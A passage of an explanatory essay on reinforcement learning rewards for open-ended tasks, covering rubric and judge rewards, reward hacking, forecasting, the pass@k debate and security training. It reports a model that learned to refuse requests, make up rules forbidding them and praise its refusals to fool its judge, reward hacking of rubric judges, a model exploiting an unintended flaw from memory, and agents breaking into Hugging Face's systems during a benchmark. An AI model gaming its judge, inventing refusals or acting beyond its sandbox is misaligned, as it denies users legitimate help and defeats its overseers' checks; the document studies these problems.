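If transfer from mathematics is weak, open-ended work needs a reward of its own. A reward model can supply one, but rubric rewards make the judgement more specific. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues used the following procedure:

1. A strong model reads a question and a reference answer, then writes a list of criteria. It labels each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.
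2. The model in training answers the question 16 times.
3. A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, scores each answer against the criteria.
4. GRPO makes the higher-scoring answers more likely, just as it does with a verifier's scores.

In one version, the judge decides separately whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is

$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here *c<sub>j</sub>* is 1 if the answer meets criterion *j* and 0 if it doesn't, and *w<sub>j</sub>* is the criterion's weight. If the only criterion is that the answer is correct, this reduces to RLVR.

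One of the training questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg patient with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The rubric has seven criteria, whose weights in this version add up to 5.3. Suppose an answer applies the formula, uses the patient's data and interprets the readings correctly, but recommends the full 780 straight away. It meets three criteria worth 2.0 points, so its reward is only 0.38. But if the other 15 attempts scored lower, GRPO would still make this dangerous answer more likely.

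A version in which the judge read the whole rubric and gave one rating from 1 to 10 worked better. Gunjal and colleagues used it to train Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions and tested the result on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark that grades answers with criteria written by doctors. The rubric-trained model scored 35.9%, compared with 23.9% for a model trained on the judge's unaided ratings and 31.7% for one whose judge also saw a reference answer.

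The reference answer alone was therefore enough to produce most of the improvement over unaided ratings. When a model wrote the rubrics without seeing a reference answer, the score was 32.0%. Rubrics seem to work largely by passing on what an expert already knows, which makes them more useful in medicine than on questions where experts have no agreed answer.

### Rewards from reference answers

A good example answer can also supply a reward with no judge running during training. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) have a model prepare the checks in advance. The model lists the key points a response should cover, picks out short keywords for each point from the example, and writes small programs that test features of style, such as length and formatting. During training, ordinary code looks for the keywords and runs the style programs, and the reward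 is the average of the content and style scores.

The content score depends on the order and number of keywords. For each key point, the code finds the longest sequence of keywords that appears in the same order in the example and the attempt, then divides its length by that of the longer keyword list. If the example has four keywords and an attempt contains three of them in the right order, the score is 3/4. Stuffing an answer with keywords lowers its score, because an attempt that contains all four and then repeats them has eight keywords and gets only 4/8.

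Jiang and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 prompts and averaged its scores on five open-ended tests. The average rose from 11.6 to 39.8. Training with a reward model gave 37.3, and training with a rubric judge gave 37.2. Imitating 100,000 example answers gave 38.5, so the method's advantage is modest. It adds less than 1% to the computation that training with random rewards would need. Its weakness is that it rewards resemblance to the examples. Jiang and colleagues used up to three examples per prompt to allow for differences in wording, but an excellent answer that takes an unexpected approach would still score badly.

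### Training the judge

RLVR can train a model to judge answers if the developer already knows which verdicts are right, because a program can then score the model's verdicts. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, train and use such a judge in two stages. They first train it to reason before giving a verdict, using answers from the same model that it will later grade. The judge then compares several of that model's answers at a time, and its verdicts become the reward. They report that this worked better than a conventional reward model or a rule-based verifier, including on instruction-following tasks with no reference answer. A judge trained on the model's own answers also beat a larger judge that had only been given instructions.

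Small differences in a judge's accuracy can greatly affect the results of training. Aggarwal and colleagues show this on problems whose answers are formulas, sets or matrices, which can be written correctly in many ways. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 13.3 across their tests before training and 31.8 after training with the large model GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Training with a much smaller judge instead lowered the average to 9.5. On a set of difficult cases, the large judge agreed with people 95% of the time and the small one 83% of the time.

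Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested trained judges on general requests. They treated GPT-OSS-120B's scores, from 0 to 9, as the standard of quality and trained smaller judges to reproduce them. The judges that reasoned first imitated GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning and then practised with the reward

$$1-\frac{(\hat{s}-s)^2}{81}$$

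where *s* is the standard's score and *ŝ* is the judge's. A judge that was three points off still earned 0.89.

The small judges then scored other models during training. When the judges gave a score immediately, the trained models earned nearly perfect marks from their own judge while their marks from GPT-OSS-120B fell. Larger judges of this kind only delayed this decline. When the judges reasoned before scoring, the marks from GPT-OSS-120B rose too. One of the models trained this way, based on Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.6% in the creative writing section of Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, compared with 85.2% for the much larger Gemini 2.5.

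### Learning to please the judge

Liu and colleagues then checked about 100 of the Llama model's answers by hand and found that it had begun to consistently refuse requests, make up rules that forbade them, and praise its own refusals. They rewrote the instructions for the judge, GPT-OSS-120B, to target this trick, but the trick still worked.

This is the main objection to training with judges, and it also weakens some of the evidence for the view, because many tests of open-ended quality rely on judge models. Yin and colleagues used AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, and checked that a second judge ranked their models in the same order. But Liu's Llama model fooled both GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1, so agreement between judges is only limited reassurance. However, Yin's chat-trained model also improved at mathematics and code, where a refusal would have scored zero.

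A simple formula from *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the problem:

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \varepsilon$$

The judge's score is the sum of the answer's true quality, the judge's biases and random error. Reward hacking happens when training raises the part of the score that comes from bias. A bias that adds the same amount to every attempt does no harm under GRPO, because GRPO subtracts the group's average score. Harmful biases, such as a preference for long answers or for answers that state they are correct, favour some attempts over others.

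Nobody can observe true quality directly, so researchers compare the training judge's scores with those of a second, stronger judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has both judges grade the model's responses every 20 steps. If the training judge's scores keep rising while the stronger judge's scores fall, that is a sign of reward hacking. A constant gap between their scores might only mean that one judge is stricter.

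Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a similar method on medical and scientific questions. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 steps, they had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 check the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. In medicine, all three rejected 39% of those criteria for the weaker judge at first and 65% by the end. For the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as marking a two-part requirement as met when the answer satisfied only half of it, or crediting a claim that the answer only hinted at.

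The weak judge's errors also hurt performance on HealthBench. The score of the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge kept improving. *Rubrics as Rewards* also used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, both in training and to grade the finished models in its main comparison, so some of the gains in that comparison may be smaller than they look.

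A better judge can't make up for what a rubric leaves out. When GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the rubrics to medical answers, they preferred those from the model trained with the strong judge 85.8% of the time. Without the rubrics, they preferred the original model's answers 78.4% of the time. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and listing the facts an answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. Models made both sets of judgments, and a comparison by doctors would be stronger evidence.

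The damage can also affect a skill that nobody meant to change. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes training a model for Indian languages with a judge that scored helpfulness. On tasks that called for English, the share of answers in the right script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%, and the model often copied the Indian-language text it had been given. The developers left this training out of the released model.

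### Making judges harder to fool

Stronger judges help but cost more. In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, replacing the weak judge with the strong one reduced the loss of overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine, and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science, on a seven-point scale. A developer can also stop training before the damage builds up, and the paper describes a warning sign that needs no outside judge. The researchers showed the model the rubric, collected its answers, and measured how likely the model was to give the same answers without the rubric. With the weak judge, this likelihood stopped rising at roughly the point where the three stronger models' scores peaked, while the training judge's scores kept rising.

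Other remedies change the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* hides a random selection of the criteria at each training step, so the list keeps changing. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for faulty criteria and repairs them before training. These methods make a rubric harder to exploit, but someone still has to work out what a good answer needs.

Developers can also combine judges with verifiers. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes an experiment in which combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open-ended ones worked better than using either alone. The developers of the Indian-language model also tried adding verifiable problems, but without success. Too many of the problems were ones the model almost always or almost never solved, so it had little to learn from them, and the judge still supplied most of the reward.

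### Rewards from real outcomes

Some open-ended tasks eventually have an objective result. Forecasting an election takes research and judgement, but developers can score the forecast against the actual winner without using a judge model to grade the reasoning. They can therefore train forecasting models on questions with known outcomes.

The usual reward is based on the Brier score, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) defines as the average of (*o* − *p*)². Here *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. A model gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it actually estimates. If it estimates a 70% chance, answering 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while answering 100% gives 0.30.

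*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) applied this to Qwen3-8B, using about 50,000 forecasting questions and news articles from at least a month before each question resolved. Many questions required a short answer, such as a name, and a confidence level. A reward based on the Brier score alone did little to encourage attempts at hard questions, because a low-confidence guess hardly affects the score. Adding a reward for correct answers improved accuracy without worsening the Brier score, and the model then answered "Unknown" only about 4% of the time. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter model that, after similar training, matched the accuracy of larger leading models and gave probabilities that better reflected how often it was right.

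Earlier improvements were modest. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that training on outcomes improved Brier scores by 5% to 10%. It also warns that forecasts can drift towards 0% and 100% if training goes on too long. One likely reason is that when a model makes several attempts at the same question, the most extreme forecast on the correct side always earns the highest reward. A model that sees the same questions repeatedly can also memorize their outcomes instead of learning to forecast.

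A single outcome is also a noisy measure of skill. If an event has an 80% chance of happening, a careless forecast of 20% will score better than a careful forecast of 80% one time in five. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) therefore combines outcomes with rubrics that score the research behind a forecast. The rubrics give quicker and more detailed feedback, but they reintroduce a judge that the model can learn to exploit.

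Developers also have to choose between getting feedback quickly and keeping the answers hidden from the model. Questions about past events give immediate feedback, but the model may have seen the answers in pretraining or may find them while searching. *AlphaBet* (2026) proves that its reward favours the best possible forecasts only if no information about the outcome leaks to the model. *FutureWorld* (2026) avoids most of this risk by asking about events that haven't happened yet and training the model once the results are in. It reports that predictions improved over eight consecutive days of training. This approach is practical for questions that resolve overnight, but a five-year forecast would provide no feedback for five years.

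Outcome rewards therefore make some open-ended tasks verifiable, especially those that soon produce a clear result. No later event settles whether an essay is well argued or a medical explanation is clear, so training on those still depends on people or judge models. If gains spread to open-ended work, short-term forecasting should catch up before long-range planning, and medical questions with agreed answers before those on which experts disagree.

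## The view that pretraining and investment set the order

On this view, a verifier makes fast progress on a task possible, but other factors determine which tasks models improve at. RLVR strengthens solutions that a model already finds sometimes, so it depends on what the model can do after pretraining. Developers also choose which checkable tasks to train on, and they favour the ones that earn money. Some of the most impressive results on long software projects may also owe a lot to how easily the work divides into small pieces.

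Someone could accept one of these claims and reject the others. The claim about pretraining has the most evidence, nearly all of it based on a measure called pass@k.

### Pass@k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a pass@1 of 2%, a pass@10 of 18% and a pass@100 of 87%. Pass@1 is the success rate a user gets from a single answer. At large *k*, pass@*k* shows whether the model can find a solution at all.

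Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@100 at the same time. Here is an invented test with two problems, taken by a model before and after RLVR:

| | Success rate, problem A | Success rate, problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@10 | Average pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30% | 2% | 16% | 58% | 93% |
| After | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% | 50% |

The trained model is almost three times as accurate on a single attempt, but the untrained model does better with ten attempts. GRPO can produce this result because a group of eight attempts at problem B contains no correct answer 85% of the time. In those groups, nothing rewards the rare correct solution, while updates from other problems keep changing the model.

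### Base models catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared RLVR-trained models with their base models on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models were more accurate on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and physics questions, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points when each had 128 attempts per question. In one of the researchers' own training runs, the share of training problems solved on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

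They concluded that RLVR makes a model more likely to produce reasoning it could already produce, but also makes it lose some rarer solutions. Six training algorithms gave similar results. Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, was not limited to reasoning the model could already produce. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved clearly more problems than its base model at every value of *k*.

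A base model given hundreds of attempts might get some answers right by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On grade-school mathematics, the base model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems. On the 2024 AIME competition, it did so for five of six, excluding an ambiguous case. The programming results don't depend much on this check, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

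The paper by Yue and colleagues was a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and much of the later research responds to it. The paper left open whether much longer training would change the result.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

The main reply is that pass@k gives base models too much credit in mathematics. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing has about a 64% chance of producing the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if the answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes before its answer, are both correct. A small reasoning model judged each solution several times, and the researchers checked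 doubtful cases by hand.

They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by RLVR on 17,000 mathematics problems. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. On the stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead up to 1,024 attempts on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The gap was larger on the 2025 problems, which appeared after the base model's training data ended. The base model could already solve nearly everything on two easier sets, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

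Wen and colleagues found that an RLVR-trained model kept a lead over its starting model on most versions of LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition programming problems. This contradicts the coding results of Yue and colleagues, who had tested different models. Both groups used starting models that had already learned from a stronger model or from example answers, so their coding results are weaker evidence of what a true base model can do.

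Wen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why rewarding only the final answer can improve reasoning. If sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than faulty reasoning, rewarding right answers favours sound reasoning on average. This requires pretraining to have already taught the model enough to separate the two, so pretraining is central even to their reply.

### Longer and staged training

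Most of the early experiments used short training runs, and a model trained with standard RLVR learns nothing from problems it never solves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that those are the problems that most need a new approach. Some researchers therefore use a curriculum, which starts with easier problems and moves on to harder ones.

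*h1* (2025) reports results from a curriculum of problems that require several steps of reasoning. Training on problems of up to three steps raised success on four-step problems from 6.70% to 15.55%, and training on up to four steps raised success on five-step problems from 3.57% to 9.23%. Before training, the model got single steps right 82.79% of the time. If a four-step problem required only four independent steps, the model would have solved about 47% of them, so long problems seem to require an extra skill that this training improved. The rise doesn't by itself prove that the model gained a new ability, because a model with a 6.70% success rate would solve a typical four-step problem at least once in 50 tries about 97% of the time. A stronger test is whether the trained model still does better than the original when both get many tries at each problem (large *k*).

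*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found evidence on both sides. Its researchers picked out 29 grade-school problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before RLVR and right afterwards. Even without RLVR, the model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. The researchers also resumed a training run that seemed to have stopped improving and continued it for 2,000 steps. Much of the early improvement had come from learning the required answer format, but the extra training raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% on a measure that forgives faulty formatting, so the model's reasoning had also improved.

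The best-known long training run is ProRL, which limited how far the model could drift from a reference model and periodically reset that reference. Its developers report that the trained model reached solutions that sampling from the base model did not, with the largest gains on tasks where the base model had been weakest, according to *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025).

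### Testing with equal budgets

Some of the reported gains from RLVR come from how researchers measured them. Tu and colleagues describe papers that give the trained model many attempts and the base model only one or a few. In the invented example above, comparing the trained model's pass@10 with the base model's pass@1 would show a gain of 34 points, but comparing both models at pass@10 shows a loss of 8 points.

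Tu and colleagues retested published RLVR models under uniform conditions, averaging 32 attempts per problem. On AIME 2024, Open-RS3-1.5B scored 30.9% instead of the published 46.7%, and STILL-3-1.5B scored 31.5% instead of 39.3%. The ProRL model came closer to its published score, with 45.6% against 48.1%, and DAPO-Qwen-32B scored slightly higher than its developers had reported. These figures compare two scores for the same trained model, so they don't measure how much of the improvement over the base model is real. They do show that a trained model's published score can be off by 15 points, which is as large as many of the disputed gains. Different random seeds and sampling settings alone can move an AIME score by 3 to 5 points.

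Another problem is that old test questions may be in a model's pretraining data. When Tu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 80% of each MATH-500 problem, it produced the right final answer 58% of the time, compared with 2.8% for a Llama model. On AIME 2025, the Qwen model's rate was zero. The Qwen models' pretraining data probably included many MATH-500 problems, so RLVR may partly be improving their recall. This affects a lot of the research, including Yin and colleagues' comparison of training on mathematics with training on chat, which used a Qwen model and MATH-500.

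A trained model may also simply answer more questions. On one set of factual questions, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 unanswered, and a version trained by reinforcement learning left 63. On the questions both answered, accuracy was 17.4% before the training and 17.1% after. DeepSeek-R1 also answered more questions than the model it was built on, but its accuracy on the shared questions rose from 27.5% to 34.6%, so this training can do more than increase the number of answers.

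### The dispute in late 2026

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared Qwen3-4B-Base with an RLVR-trained version on 120 AIME problems. They also built a hybrid that runs both models at every token. The hybrid samples from the base model when both models have the same first choice for the next token, and otherwise uses the trained model's first choice. The trained model supplies only about 4% of the tokens.

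| | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| RLVR-trained model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Hybrid | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |

The trained model's lead disappears by 256 attempts, as in the 2025 experiments. The score counts only final answers, so some of the base model's successes could again be lucky.

In the main experiment, the hybrid recovered 90.5% of the trained model's gain in pass@1. Making the base model begin every answer with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, produced some of the gain, raising pass@1 from 10.0% to 13.2%. But rules that inserted "Wait" at fixed points, to imitate the trained model's habit of stopping to check, cut accuracy by more than half. The trained model's advantage seems to come from making a few decisions at the right moments.

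The hybrid also beat the trained model at 256 attempts, so RLVR can teach useful choices even when the trained model covers no more problems than its base. The hybrid's lead over the base model was less certain, and it used more computation per attempt because it ran both models. Zhang and colleagues don't take the result as proof that RLVR creates reasoning the base model could never produce.

Most researchers on both sides would now accept that ordinary RLVR makes a model much more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. They still disagree about how much long or staged training can add beyond that. Wen and colleagues note that most of the experiments use models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, because RLVR is expensive, while the leading systems are trained on a far larger scale.

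The disagreement is also partly about what counts as a new ability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomical number of attempts, even random text would eventually contain a correct solution. If a base model solves a problem once in a million tries, its pass@256 is about 0.03%, and nobody would say it can solve the problem. If training on a series of easier problems then raised its success rate to 50%, the ability would be new in practice, even though the base model could already produce a solution on rare occasions. Similarly, when GPT-6 Astra settled open Erdős conjectures, its proofs were new to mathematics, but whether RLVR made them possible depends on how often the base model would have found them.

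### The same verifier with different pretraining

If pretraining matters as much as this view claims, the same verifier should give very different results with different models. Rahman and colleagues, whose experiments with graph puzzles showed some transfer to mathematics, tested this directly. They trained Qwen and Llama models on only eight mathematics problems. By the time its training reward levelled off, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had gained 29.7 points on MATH500. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained 10.8, although it reached its maximum reward much sooner, after 55 steps instead of 302. The researchers attribute this to memorization, since the Llama models often reached correct answers through reasoning that didn't support them. (Qwen's familiarity with MATH500 may inflate its score, but it also gained more on a set of difficult science problems.)

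Pretraining even affected how good the verifier had to be. Qwen models still improved at mathematics when many of the reference answers were wrong. The Llama model did noticeably worse once half of them were wrong, and so did Qwen on graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining data. Although these puzzles are perfectly checkable, Qwen models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters failed all 16 attempts, so the researchers could not train them on the puzzles.

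The difference between the model families isn't fixed. Rahman and colleagues gave a Llama base model more pretraining on mathematics, then trained it to imitate worked examples of reasoning. RLVR then succeeded in conditions where it had previously failed. The worked examples were essential, and the extra pretraining made them more effective.

Slow progress in pretraining could also explain why judgement lags behind mathematics. Greenblatt's post on software tasks suggests that judgement in a field comes mostly from pretraining or from reinforcement learning in that field. In early 2026, Greenblatt guessed that pretraining was advancing two or three times more slowly than AI overall, though it might speed up that year. If Greenblatt is right about where judgement comes from, faster progress in pretraining should improve it even in fields where nobody has built a better check.

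### Training attention

Developers decide what goes into pretraining and which environments to build for reinforcement learning. Karpathy (2026), in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, added this to the argument of the 2025 essay on verifiability. The post contains an edited conversation with an investor and a summary of it that an AI model wrote, which gives a rough formula:

$$\text{capability spike} \approx \text{verifiability} \times \text{training attention} \times \text{data coverage} \times \text{economic value}$$

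Because the factors multiply, a perfectly checkable task that gets no training attention shows no spike. The factors also overlap, since economic value is the main reason Karpathy gives for developers' attention. In the conversation itself, Karpathy simplified them to "verifiable" and "labs care".

Karpathy's main example is chess. GPT-4 played much better than GPT-3.5, even though a program could tell instantly who had won a game in both cases. Karpathy attributes much of the improvement to OpenAI's decision to add a large amount of chess data to the pretraining set, though some people took it as a sign of general progress. He gives no measurements, so it's hard to say how much GPT-4 would have improved at chess without the extra data.

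Counting the letters in "strawberry" is even easier to check, and models were notorious for getting it wrong until developers fixed the problem. Wen and colleagues' results fit the same pattern. DAPO-Qwen-32B was trained only on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. It improved on AIME, where answers are whole numbers, but not on Minerva, which has many physics problems and less uniform answers. Materials research, where extra training helped a small model so much, may also have lacked attention more than a verifier.

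Karpathy says that AI labs build more training environments where the economic value is higher, and names code as an example, but he gives no spending figures for any domain. Counting environments wouldn't measure attention well either, because a realistic simulated office or laboratory costs much more to build than a programming exercise with tests. Without spending figures, someone could explain any strength or weakness after the fact by assuming that labs had given it more or less attention. The claim is most useful when somebody can point to a specific decision, as with the chess data.

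### Projects that split into parts

A reply to Greenblatt's post questions what the months of useful work in its software trials really show. Many of the projects, it argues, are easy to divide among workers who know very little about the whole. This is especially true when an agent is recreating an existing program and already has a full set of tests. A worker can do the following:

1. pick one failing test
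2. look at the original program to see what should happen
3. write the missing code
4. run all the tests to make sure nothing else has broken

A project with 400 failing tests, each of which takes a newcomer a day to fix, is more than a year and a half of work for one person. But nobody needs more understanding of the project than they can gain in a day. The reply therefore proposes measuring a project's time horizon by how long each person would have to stay on it for a large supply of people to finish it. By that measure, a project that looks like months of work may have a horizon of only a few days or a week.

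Greenblatt thought this reasonably likely and agreed that the coordinating program in the trials mostly works by dividing up tasks, but added that such a short horizon can still have large effects. If agents could match a team whose members each stay for a week, a company could use them to speed up a lot of AI research, provided it could split the research up. Agents may also be better than people at working this way, because they can quickly absorb written notes from whoever did the previous part.

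If the argument is right, agents will do worse on software that is hard to build piece by piece, even when it has excellent tests. Greenblatt gives distributed systems, which run across many computers, and software built around complicated algorithms as likely examples. Overall design should also be poor, because no worker is responsible for the whole. The trials did produce low-quality code, but training on tests that don't measure quality would also cause that, so the result doesn't help to choose between the explanations. A better experiment would give agents two projects that have equally thorough tests but differ in how easily they can be built piece by piece.

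### Does investment follow verifiability?

The two views lead to the same prediction for ordinary programming, which has good tests, plenty of pretraining data and a large market. Their predictions differ for tasks that have only some of these advantages.

| Task | Verifiability alone predicts | Pretraining and investment predict |
|---|---|---|
| A puzzle with a perfect checker that is rare in pretraining data | Early gains | No gains until the model can solve it sometimes |
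| A checkable task with little commercial value | Early gains | Late gains, unless a developer happens to train on it |
| A well-tested program whose parts all depend on each other | Early gains | Later gains than on a program that divides easily |
| Medical advice, which is hard to check but valuable and widely written about | Late gains | Earlier gains than its poor checks would suggest |

The last row also applies to biology, where models get much of their knowledge from pretraining.

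Those who think verifiability sets the order can answer that investment follows verifiability. A developer who spends another million dollars on coding environments can expect better coding, because tests allow more computing power to improve the model. The same money spent on a task without a reliable reward may only produce a model that gets high scores from its judge. Developers therefore spend more on code partly because it is checkable, so some of the effect attributed to "training attention" is due to verifiability. Karpathy partly agrees, saying that verifiability makes a task tractable because developers can apply a huge amount of reinforcement learning to it.

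The same answer applies to the other two claims. Tests allow a newcomer to repair one part of a program without understanding the rest. An ability that shows up only in pass@256 is of little use unless something can pick out the correct attempt. Without a verifier, a user of Qwen3-4B-Base gets a right answer to an AIME problem about one time in ten, even though the model can solve most of the problems given enough attempts. A verifier can select the right attempt when the model is in use, or RLVR can use the verifier during training to make right attempts more common.

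This is a good answer for code, but it doesn't explain chess or letter counting, where models stayed weak until developers focused on those tasks, even though the results are very easy to check. Nor does it explain why developers pay for medical-conversation rubrics, which are expensive to write and easy to exploit. In those cases, developers seem to choose tasks by their value. A good verifier makes progress easier, but developers still decide what to work on. They may neglect an easily checked task for years if nobody wants the result, or invest in a sufficiently valuable one despite poor checks.

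## Where computer hacking sits on the verifiability spectrum

Much of computer hacking is easy to check. A trainer can plant a secret string of characters on a test machine, and if the model returns the string, its attack has worked. The trainer can detect some flaws by checking whether an input crashes the program. After each attempt, the trainer can restore the machine from a saved copy and let the model try again. Organisers of security competitions have used planted strings, known as flags, to check attacks for decades.

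Real attacks also involve work that is much harder to check. Attackers may spend weeks inside an organisation's network while its staff try to find and remove them, and the outcome depends on how those particular staff react.

### Three hacking tasks

The table applies the five properties from *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* to three tasks. The last row adds Karpathy's requirement that a model be able to start again.

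| | Finding a flaw | Showing that an attacker can exploit it | Running a long operation against live defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Yes for crashes, less so for other flaws | Yes, the model gets the secret or doesn't | Partly; success has several meanings |
| Fast checking | Seconds | Seconds to minutes | Days or weeks |
| Checking at scale | Good, given enough computers | Good, given enough computers | Limited by the number of defenders |
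| Low noise | Good for crashes, poor for opinions about code | Very good if there is only one way to the secret | Poor |
| Graded reward | Limited | Yes, from intermediate steps | Possible, but hard to compare between exercises |
| Can start again | Yes | Yes | The computers can, but the people remember |

Crashes reveal only some flaws. In a logic bug, a program breaks the unwritten rules for how it should behave but keeps running normally, as when a shop's website shows one customer another customer's orders. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that such bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect.

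Researchers who train models to spot flaws by reading code therefore often use a judge model. *From SFT to RL* (2026) compares several rewards, from one that checks only the model's verdict on whether the code is flawed to one based on a judge's assessment of its reasoning. A program can easily check the verdict, but the model can guess it without understanding the code. In *VULPO* (2025), training worked better when the reward also covered where the flaw was and why it mattered. The paper calls the judge's reliability critical. Its judge was GPT-OSS-120B, which a model trained by Liu and colleagues had learned to fool on general requests.

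Exploitation has the cleanest check, which can also give partial credit. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the ExploitBench benchmark uses programs to confirm up to 16 achievements for each flaw, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. But in one ExploitBench task, GPT-6 Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead exploited a different historical flaw in the same software from memory. ExploitGym, a similar benchmark, also uses a judge model to confirm that each attack used the intended flaw.

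Models can also act outside the test environment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes an incident in which agents working on ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A security environment therefore needs strong isolation as well as a good verifier.

Operations against live defenders would be far too slow for ordinary RLVR. If each exercise took two weeks and a developer could staff 20 at once, a training step with 512 attempts would take about a year. The scores would also be noisy, because an attack's success would depend partly on luck, such as whether the defenders are busy or happen to check the right record. Defenders who have seen an attack will recognise it next time, so restoring the computers doesn't fully reset the test. Simulated defenders would solve these problems, but the model would then be practising against a simulation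 instead of real people.

### Training on security tasks

*Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (2025) notes that security datasets often lack plentiful tasks with objective checks. CTF stands for capture the flag, a competition format in which players look for planted strings called flags. The researchers wrote a program that generates cryptography puzzles from 50 families, changing the details and the hidden flag each time. Training with GRPO significantly improved an agent's ability to solve problems with tools. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) used a more realistic goal, full control of a Linux machine. The main reward came from a program that confirmed the agent had gained control, and an optional part favoured quicker success.

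By October 2026, developers were training on such tasks at a much larger scale. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes two models trained on code, office work, visual design and security together. In the security tasks, the model gets a program with a known flaw and must construct an input that triggers it. Xiaomi chose this task partly because OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that automatically tests open-source software, has recorded tens of thousands of flaws confirmed by people.

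Designing Xiaomi's verifier took some care because a large program can crash in dozens of ways unrelated to the intended flaw. One existing check accepts an input if it crashes the flawed version but not the repaired one. This check gives wrong results if the repair was incomplete or if an unrelated change between the versions affects the outcome. Judge models gave different verdicts on the same input. Xiaomi's verifier compares the type and location of the crash with those in the original report, which takes almost no compute and always gives the same answer.

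Each training step covered about 25,000 attempts across all subjects, compared with 512 for R1-Zero. The table compares the new models, Pro and Flash, with Xiaomi's previous best. Pro has about three times as many parameters as Flash.

| Test | Task | V2.5 Pro | V2.6 Flash | V2.6 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Trigger a known flaw | 40.0 | 95.1 | 94.0 |
| SEC Bench Pro | Trigger a complex flaw | 17.7 | 47.5 | 66.3 |
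| ExploitBench | Build an exploit, with partial credit | 16.6 | 25.3 | 47.9 |
| ExploitGym | Build a complete exploit | 0.2 | 6.0 | 17.8 |
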